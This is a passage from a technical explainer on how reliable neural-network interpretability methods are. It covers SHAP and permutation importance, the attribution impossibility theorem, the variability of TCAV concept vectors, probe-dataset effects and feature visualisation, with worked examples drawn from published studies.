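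Conditional methods can also disagree with each other. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each variable to a normal distribution, generate new values consistent with the correlations, and convert back. They prove that their two ways of generating the values both preserve the original distribution if the converted variables are jointly normal. In a linear model with interactions, fitted to Boston house prices, one variable had an importance of about 220 under ordinary permutation, 0.72 under one conditional method and 54 under the other. For a neural network on the same data, the conditional methods also lowered the scores, but the methods broadly agreed on which variables were most important.

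The main alternative for curves is accumulated local effects (ALE). The analyst divides a variable's range into short intervals and measures how much the output changes, for the records in each interval, when the variable moves from one end of the interval to the other. The curve is the running total of the average changes. Records stay close to their real values, but opposite effects still cancel. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 0, so the ALE curve is flat too.

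### A variable that matters can have an average SHAP value of zero

SHAP also mixes values from different records, because it takes the values of absent variables from the background data. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house that the linear model valued at 6.0, but for which one variable had a SHAP value of 448. Some of the mixed records used to compute that SHAP value had predicted prices as low as −1,000.

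Mixing can also make an important variable disappear. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ unless $x_2$ is B, in which case it outputs $-7x_1$. The dataset, which also serves as the background, has four records:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals $x_1$ on every record, yet SHAP attributes the output entirely to $x_2$. When only $x_1$ is present, a quarter of the background records supply B, so the average output is $\tfrac34x_1-\tfrac14\cdot7x_1=-x_1$. Adding $x_1$ first therefore changes the output by $-x_1$ and adding it second changes it by $+x_1$, so the two changes cancel. Ordinary permutation importance instead overstates the importance of $x_1$. It gives $x_1$ a score of 7 in squared error, whereas a network that output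 $x_1$ for every input would score 1.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a similar case with continuous variables in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They were concerned with scientists who drop variables because their average SHAP values are small. To address this, they propose shuffling every column independently before computing SHAP, so that the average covers all combinations of values. In the four-record example, this raises the score of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. They proved that a variable's SHAP values are zero on all these combinations if and only if the output never depends on that variable there.

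A small score gives a weaker guarantee than a score of zero. For outputs between 0 and 1, if the average over shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores the variable imitates the network with a mean squared difference below $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of variables. With ten variables and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is 0.1. Above $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the bound exceeds 0.25 and is useless, because a constant output of 0.5 always has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25. The difference is also averaged over shuffled records, of which only a small share may be realistic.

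Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately add the impossible records that Hooker and Mentch want to avoid. The two recommendations are compatible because someone who deletes a variable wants to know whether the network uses it on any input, even an impossible one.

### The impossibility theorem for single inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline $\mu$, such as the background records:

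$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each variable, a variable's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained.

Suppose someone sees the scores for one input and wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as one variable increases slightly. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling output and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable network. For any rule that uses only the scores,

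$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for both. The same limit holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays constant". The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the network could be any function in a rich class. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

The proof is easiest to see with one variable, where the score is the output at $x$ minus the average output. One network might rise near $x$ and another fall, with both outputting 1 at $x$. Changing each network far from $x$ can make both average outputs 0 without affecting the behaviour near $x$. Both scores are then 1, so they can't be used to tell which network rises near $x$.

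This is a worst case, and the scores might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to guess whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat random guessing on images.

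Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network directly on changed inputs. For ten variables, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a variable moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. They assume a known limit on how fast the output can change.

The theorem doesn't cover averages, and Bilodeau and colleagues set global methods aside. Their proof relies on changing the network away from the one input being explained, but an average over a dataset includes many of those other inputs. The result on shuffled data shows that SHAP values from enough inputs can establish whether a network uses a variable at all. However, the mean absolute SHAP value can't show direction, since networks that output $x_1$ and $-x_1$ receive the same score. An applicant also can't learn from a global score whether a higher income would help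 in her case.

### How much SHAP varies between runs

Hwang and colleagues' study of SHAP reruns distinguishes three sources of randomness. Training produces different weights on each run, the program samples background records, and the estimator may evaluate only some of the subsets $S$. The study used four tabular datasets and five types of model, two of them neural networks. Each run used 100 background records and at most 1,024 subsets.

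On the larger credit dataset, reruns disagreed about the top-ranked variable in 42.9% of comparisons, versus 4.4% and 5.9% for the same type of network on the two small datasets. The 1,024 subsets used on the larger dataset are all the possible ones, so the background sample is the likely cause. Choosing a more representative sample reduced the disagreement to 32.0%. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three variables from 49% to 19%. However, even with 100 records, one run over the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

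When Kernel SHAP, the most common general-purpose estimator, evaluated only a sample of the subsets, the explainer seed should have fixed that sample but had no effect. Someone who sets the seed may wrongly believe that the run is repeatable.

Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement separately for each input and did not test whether averages over a dataset vary between runs. Averaging should reduce errors that are independent across inputs, but it won't remove an error that all the inputs share, such as one that can arise when a run uses the same background sample throughout.

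For example, suppose the output includes the term $\beta x$, where $x$ is 1 for 10% of people and 0 for the rest. If the share of ones in the background sample is $\hat p$, the SHAP value of $x$ is $\beta(x-\hat p)$, and its mean absolute value over the population is

$$|\beta|\,(0.1+0.8\,\hat p)$$

With 100 background records, $\hat p$ has a standard deviation of 0.03. The global score then averages $0.18|\beta|$, with a standard deviation of $0.024|\beta|$, or about 13% of the average. Two variables with similar scores could easily swap ranks. Explaining more people's predictions would not reduce this error, but redrawing the background for each input or using a larger background would.

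Retraining a model can also change its ranking of input importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when variables are strongly correlated and many models fit equally well.

### Which SHAP values can be exact

An exact SHAP calculation evaluates every subset of the input variables and uses the whole background dataset, so it gives the same result every time. With $d$ variables, there are $2^d$ subsets. For ten variables and 36,000 background records, a direct calculation runs the network about 37 million times for each input explained. With 30 variables, there are over a billion subsets. Hwang and colleagues came close to an exact calculation on their smallest dataset, which has eight variables, by using all 256 subsets and all 313 training records. Disagreement between runs then rounded to zero.

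Exact calculation can be much faster for models with certain structures. Marzouk and colleagues worked out where this is possible for interventional SHAP, the version defined above. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) adds results for binarised networks, which restrict their internal numbers to two values.

| Model | Efficient exact calculation? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Yes |
| Decision tree | Yes |
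| Tree ensemble with a numerical output | Yes |
| Tree ensemble that classifies by majority vote | No (NP-hard or worse) |
| General neural network | No (NP-hard or worse) |
| Binarised network of fixed width and sparsity | Yes |

"NP-hard" means that a fast method for all such models would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. For neural networks, the computation remains NP-hard even when a single reference record replaces the background. It also remains NP-hard for binarised networks when only their depth is limited.

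TreeSHAP, the standard program for trees, is therefore deterministic once the analyst has chosen the background, as are exact programs for linear models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists similar methods for several other kinds of model, including some specialised networks. Whether the calculation is tractable also depends on how SHAP is defined. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) studied the original version, which draws absent variables conditionally on the present ones, and found the calculation intractable even for logistic regression.

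For general networks, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses tools for proving properties of neural networks to compute a lower and an upper bound on each SHAP value, then narrows the bounds until they meet at the exact value. An analyst could stop once the intervals for two variables no longer overlap, since their order is then certain. That order would hold only for the chosen background, and it could still be affected by the extrapolation problem, because the zeros for $x_1$ in the four-record example are exact SHAP values.

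## Testing a network for human concepts

SHAP values and effect curves describe a network in terms of its input variables, which in an image classifier are single pixels. Concept tests use human ideas such as "striped" instead. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017).

### The steps of TCAV

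Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes influence an image classifier's score for "zebra".

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the CAV is the direction at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped pictures.
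4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for input $x$, let $F_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity in step 4 is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{F_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-F_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla F_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

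and the TCAV score in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\left|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs from class $k$. In a layer with two units, let $v=(0.8,0.6)$, and let the gradients for three zebra photographs be $(2,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$. The sensitivities are 2.2, 0.2 and −0.5, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The first photograph counts no more than the second, although its sensitivity is eleven times as large.

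A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means it lowers the zebra score for almost all of them. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a CAV for "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

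Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, the caption or both, so they removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people looked at heatmaps of important pixels for two of the networks and picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can work, though it covered only three classes and two very distinct concepts.

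### Errors that more sampling reduces

TCAV scores vary between reruns mainly because each rerun draws different random pictures. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study how much a CAV varies as the number of random pictures $N$ grows. They keep the concept pictures fixed, since labelled examples are scarce. For CAVs from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they prove that the sum of the variances of their components falls in proportion to $1/N$ under mild conditions.

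The proof is very short for a simpler kind of CAV, which skips the classifier and subtracts the average activation of the random pictures, $\bar z$, from that of the concept pictures, $\bar x$. Only $\bar z$ varies between runs. If $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the activations for random pictures, the total variance of this difference-of-means CAV is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

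Wenkmann and Garreau checked these results on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with $N$ between 10 and 300, and fitted a curve of the form $a/N+b$ to each set of variances. The constant $b$ should be zero if the $1/N$ rule holds exactly. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

| How the CAV is fitted | Variance at $N=10$ | Variance at $N=300$ | Reduction |
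|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact $1/N$ rule would give a 30-fold reduction. The support vector machine, the default classifier in the original TCAV software, falls far short of that here. Part of the gap may arise because the theory assumes large $N$ and a classifier fitted to the exact optimum, while the software's training procedure adds its own randomness.

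The TCAV score behaves differently from the CAV. In the same layer, with logistic regression, its variance fell from about 0.0053 at $N=10$ to 0.0015 at $N=300$, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.00134. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. A slight change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, and the score depends only on signs. Since all the inputs share one CAV, many of them can flip together. If 7% of the zebra photographs flipped together, with a 50% chance of all being positive, the variance of the score would be $0.07^2/4\approx0.0012$, close to the fitted plateau.

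If an input's sensitivity is close to but not exactly zero, its sign will eventually stop changing, but that may take more random pictures than anyone uses. The plateau also differs between settings. For one layer of a network that predicts income from census data, using a support vector machine as the classifier, the fitted plateau corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 for the concept "female" and 0.31 for "male". One run could easily give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.4. But in one layer of a text classifier, difference-of-means CAVs produced almost no plateau.

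Averaging the scores from $r$ independent runs divides their variance by $r$, whether or not a single run has reached its plateau. Suppose the analyst can afford 2,000 random pictures in total and splits them equally among the runs. Each run then has $N=2000/r$ pictures, and the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{a}{2000/r}+b\right)=\frac{a}{2000}+\frac{b}{r}$$

The first term doesn't depend on how the analyst splits the pictures. More runs help only by reducing the second term, which comes from the plateau. With the values fitted to the ResNet-50 layer, $a=0.0396$ and $b=0.00134$, the result is:

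| Runs | Random pictures per run | Variance of the average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00136 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.00015 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

The first row is an extrapolation well beyond $N=300$, but Wenkmann and Garreau also ran the experiment with 2,000 random pictures and found that the variance fell as the number of runs rose.

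The last row estimates a slightly different quantity from the other rows, although it looks best. If an input's true sensitivity is positive and as large as the standard deviation of its estimate at $N=100$, the estimate is positive in 62% of runs at $N=10$, 84% at $N=100$ and practically all at $N=2000$. Runs with small $N$ therefore pull the average score towards 0.5, and averaging more of them won't correct this. Two analysts who use different values of $N$ may get different averages, each with a tiny error bar.

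Wenkmann and Garreau advise anyone who needs the CAV itself, for example to steer a model's output or remove a bias, to use the difference of means and as many random pictures as possible. They cite a finding that the difference of means is about 46 times faster than logistic regression on average. For a stable TCAV score, they advise averaging several runs with a modest $N$. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long. The right numbers depend on the network, the layer and the software, so an analyst has to measure them again in each new setting.

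Using many runs also makes the t-test very easy to pass. At $N=10$ in the layer above, one run's score has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.003. An average score of 0.51 would differ significantly from 0.5, even though the concept has almost no consistent effect.

### Precise estimates of the wrong direction

More random pictures bring a classifier's CAV closer to the direction that best separates the two sets, but the concept may move the activations in a different direction. In a hypothetical layer with two units, stripes raise unit 1 by 1 and have no effect on unit 2. The picture's brightness adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both units, and each unit also has its own noise with variance 0.25. A classifier can use unit 2 to estimate the brightness and subtract it from unit 1. The weights of the best linear classifier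 are therefore proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, although stripes move the activations along $(1,0)$.

If the zebra score is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, moving along $(1,0)$ raises it at a rate of 1, so stripes raise the score of every zebra picture. Moving along the classifier's CAV, $(1,-0.8)$, lowers it, because $1-1.6=-0.6$. The TCAV score should be 1, but this CAV gives 0. With enough random pictures, every rerun would give the same wrong score, and the result would pass any significance test.

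*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls influences like the brightness "distractors" and proposes pattern-based CAVs to deal with them. This method predicts the activations from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. When the label is either "present" or "absent", the resulting CAV points in the same direction as the difference of means. In the two-unit example this gives $(1,0)$, since the average brightness is the same in both sets.

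Pahde and colleagues compared both kinds of CAV with a known concept direction, taken from pairs of images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, and on three datasets, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the known direction, while the CAVs from concept classifiers better separated images with the concept from those without it. The researchers therefore still recommend a classifier for detecting concepts in images.

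They also trained three networks on artificial birds, where each class has one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts are random. The networks have to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with pattern-based CAVs, but in only one with the classifiers' CAVs. However, scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure can't detect a wrong sign like the one in the two-unit example.

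Wenkmann and Garreau report that the fitting methods gave very similar CAVs in their experiments, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings could be true, because the difference between the methods depends on how strongly the distractors correlate the units in a layer. Pattern-based CAVs solve only part of the problem, because if the striped pictures are also brighter on average than the random ones, the difference of means will include brightness too.

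### Changing the probe dataset

Concept tests need pictures with labelled concepts, and analysts who explain the same network often use different collections of pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how this choice affects explanations of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the same network using two collections with labelled objects and parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

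*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one of the methods they tested, labels single units rather than looking for a direction. It compares the image regions where a unit is most active with the regions people have marked as, say, "bed" or "grass". The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The unit gets the label of the best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a fairly lenient threshold.

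With both datasets, 123 units passed the threshold. The appendix lists all of them and marks 69 as having very different labels, although the main text gives the number as 60. Some of the remaining units had labels that differed only in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant". A few examples show how large the other differences could be:

| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Score | Label with Pascal | Score |
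|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | television | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |

Single units can respond to several unrelated things, so unit 239 might detect both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this, but both concepts passed the threshold in only 7 of the 69 units. For the rest, the label depends heavily on which concepts and pictures a dataset contains. Repeating the analysis with only one of the datasets would not reveal this.

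CAVs also changed with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one CAV to each dataset and compared the pair. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired CAVs were not much more alike than unrelated directions.

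On average, the classifiers behind these CAVs gave a picture with the concept a higher value than a picture without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Even this high accuracy doesn't determine a unique CAV, because many directions can separate the same pictures. The direction a classifier finds depends on what else varies in the data. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression throughout, so it isn't clear how much more alike pattern-based CAVs would have been.

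They recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they suggest resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's outputs. When they did this, the retrained copy matched the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation that uses only the labelled concepts in those images should do no better. But few datasets have concept labels, so analysts often have little choice of probe data.

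An explanation that traces "bathroom" back to "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network can recognise those objects at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to recognise about 1,200 commonly used concepts, and scored them with a precision measure that adjusts for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9% and showers 18.8%. A concept that is hard to recognise may still correlate with the output, but it is doubtful that the network uses it.

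### Layers, linked concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three further problems. For part of this work, they used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes and controlled how the concepts related to the classes.

The first is the choice of layer. Many units replace negative sums with zero, so adding 1 to a sum of 2 raises the unit's activation, while adding 1 to a sum of −3 changes nothing. The same step in one layer therefore affects the next layer differently for different inputs. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a fixed step in one layer can have the same effect as a fixed step in a later layer for every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a part that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

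CAVs for "striped" from two layers are therefore different directions with different effects, and their TCAV scores can conflict. To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues compared each score with the average score of CAVs from random pictures. Their consistency score is $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which the concept scores above this baseline; it is 1 when all layers give the same result and 0 when they split evenly. The consistency score averaged 0.84 on the artificial images and 0.87 on photographs. It was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases on the artificial images and 14% on photographs, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. In one network, adjacent layers gave opposite results on whether crosses made a class more or less likely, even though classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

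One recommendation is to test the concept at several layers. A result is more convincing when the layers agree, but averaging a positive and a negative score would hide a real difference in how the layers represent the concept.

Correlated concepts cause a different problem. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images where colour and shape were independent, and another on images where only triangles could be red. Both had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. That network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Its CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in partly the same direction, so "red" scored highly because of the effect of triangles. In a third version of the data, where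 red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Cosine similarities between the CAVs reveal such links. They can also reveal opposites. The CAV for "red" had negative similarity with those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green". Redrawing the random pictures doesn't separate concepts that the network has learned to represent together. An analyst can only compare the similarities with the relations she expects, and treat a high score for either of two linked concepts with caution.

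CAVs can also depend on position. Where a layer's channels are grids, the size of the CAV's components at each grid point shows which parts of the picture count most towards the TCAV score. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the CAV was also concentrated on the left. This can be useful when it is deliberate. For a class of striped triangles on the left, CAVs for "striped on the left" had high scores, while those for "striped on the right" often didn't differ significantly from the baseline. But if the examples are off-centre by accident, the analyst may conclude that a network doesn't use a concept that it does use elsewhere in the picture.

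### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied all these checks to a medical case, modelled on an earlier study of skin-cancer diagnosis. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, and for things that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a ruler in the photograph. For each concept, they used 70 example pictures and fitted 30 CAVs with different random seeds.

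The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin images, and guessing would give 50%. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared each concept with images in which dermatologists had marked the sign as absent, which raised accuracy to 60–75%. Many of the TCAV scores looked convincing because they agreed across layers, and irregular or atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

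The cosine similarities were evidence against this reading. Among the CAVs trained against the "absent" images, those with opposite meanings were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Both CAVs were trained against the same "absent" images, so they may largely have captured whether an image had any vascular structures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although the results were stable across layers and medically plausible.

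CAVs for the irrelevant items were more accurate, at 80–90%, but still needed checking. The one for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random improved its accuracy, but the uneven pattern mostly remained. For the ruler, the results from one layer suggested that it made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, while those from another suggested that it made the diagnosis less likely. The two layers' CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either result.

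## Synthetic images that maximise a unit's activation

Concept tests need labelled pictures, and the results depend on which ones the analyst uses. Activation maximisation, which many researchers call feature visualisation, can start without any. A program synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and the analyst looks at the image to work out what the unit detects. The most widely used recipe comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which applied it to GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1.

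### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

1. Start with an image of random noise, $x$.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation, $a(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

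$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

5. Repeat from step 2. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps.

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The target can be a neuron, a channel, a class score or any direction in a layer. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies the method to features that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

With no further restrictions, the result is mostly noise: fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Programs therefore maximise

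$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, although it suppresses real edges along with the noise. Many programs also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger restriction allows only images that a separate generative model can produce. These look the most realistic, but it is hard to know which details come from the network and which from the generator.

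Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image, instead of adjusting its pixels. This leaves the maxima where they are, but it can affect which one the program reaches.

### How the starting point and the regulariser change the image

Suppose a unit has two pixels as inputs, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is $x_1x_2$, so the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$. Gradient ascent from $(0.1,0.2)$ raises both pixels until the image is all white, while ascent from $(-0.1,-0.2)$ lowers both until it is all black. The activation is 1 in both cases. Someone who saw only the white image might conclude that the unit detects brightness, when it actually responds to two pixels with the same sign.

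This unit's two peaks are equally high, but in a real network some peaks are lower than others. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that gradient ascent finds only a local maximum.

Olah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in GoogLeNet. One unit's image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to dog fur. The images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. The reward for variety can also add unrelated details to the images.

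The regulariser can matter as much as the starting point. Suppose an image consists of coarse stripes of strength $s$ and a fine checkerboard of strength $c$, and the activation is $s+3c$. With a penalty on both patterns, the program maximises

$$s+3c-\tfrac12\left(s^2+kc^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the extra weight on fine patterns. The best image has $s=1$ and $c=3/k$. With $k=1$ the checkerboard is three times as strong as the stripes, and with $k=30$ it is a tenth as strong. The unit is the same in both cases, and it always responds more to the checkerboard.

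Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Removing the random transformations from the 2017 recipe raised the images' average class score from 3.2 to 12.4 but made the images less natural. The images that analysts normally see therefore score well below the maximum.

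People recognise objects mainly by how the waves in an image line up (the phase), and much less by how strong each wave is (the magnitude). Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phase. This makes the explanation depend on a dataset again, the $D$ in $E(f,D,h,s)$, since different photographs could give different averages. Fixing the magnitudes also makes some patterns harder to show, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a network's reliance on a spurious pattern may require an image that departs from natural magnitudes.

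### Differences between runs

The random seed determines the starting noise and any random transformations. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the results of different seeds on a network that predicts a person's brain activity from what they see. They synthesised images for seven brain regions, using five seeds for each and the same settings throughout.

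The general type of image was the same across seeds, but the details changed. Images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines in varying arrangements, and images for a motion-sensitive region all contained streaks. Bladon and Bent judged this by eye and considered five runs too few for formal statistics. They also replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their program had ever produced, so only four of the images for that region were unselected.

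The images still differed between runs when the seed was fixed. The program used low-precision arithmetic on a graphics processor, where rounding can differ slightly between runs, and these differences grew during optimisation. Recording the network, settings and seed may therefore not be enough to reproduce an image exactly.

The main synthetic face image gave a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face, though Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend choosing a representative image by inspection. This makes the published image easier to interpret, but it lets analysts pick the run that best fits what they expect. Publishing all the runs would avoid this.

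### Different routes to the same output

A synthetic image of a cat might activate the "cat" unit for different reasons from a photograph of a cat. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in Inception-V1. For units in the last layer, where each is known to stand for one class, they compared the activations that synthetic and natural images produced in all earlier layers.

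Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, ranks a layer's units by activation for each of two images and computes the correlation between the two rankings. If four units have activations of 1, 5, 2 and 9 for one image and 10, 40, 30 and 90 for another, the rankings are identical and the correlation is 1. The second image's larger activations don't affect the result, which is useful because synthetic images tend to produce unusually high activations.

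A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since two unrelated photographs also activate many of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between natural images of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between natural images of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ the average between a class's synthetic images and its natural ones. The normalised score is

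$$\frac{r_{\text{syn}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if a synthetic cat is as similar to natural cats as they are to each other, and 0 if it is only as similar to them as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza is. For instance, if natural cats have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with photographs of other things, a synthetic cat that has a correlation of 0.32 with natural cats would score 0.1.

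The scores were close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The rise is weak evidence of a shared route, because any image that strongly activates the "cat" unit has to produce cat-like activations in the layers just before it.

The scores stayed low even in middle layers that researchers had described as detecting complex patterns and parts of objects. Low scores in only the first few layers would not be a serious problem, since a drawing of a cat can be useful even with the wrong colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. They tested one method on one network's class units, so the result may differ for other methods. They propose that new methods should pass the same check, though passing it would not prove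 that a method is faithful.

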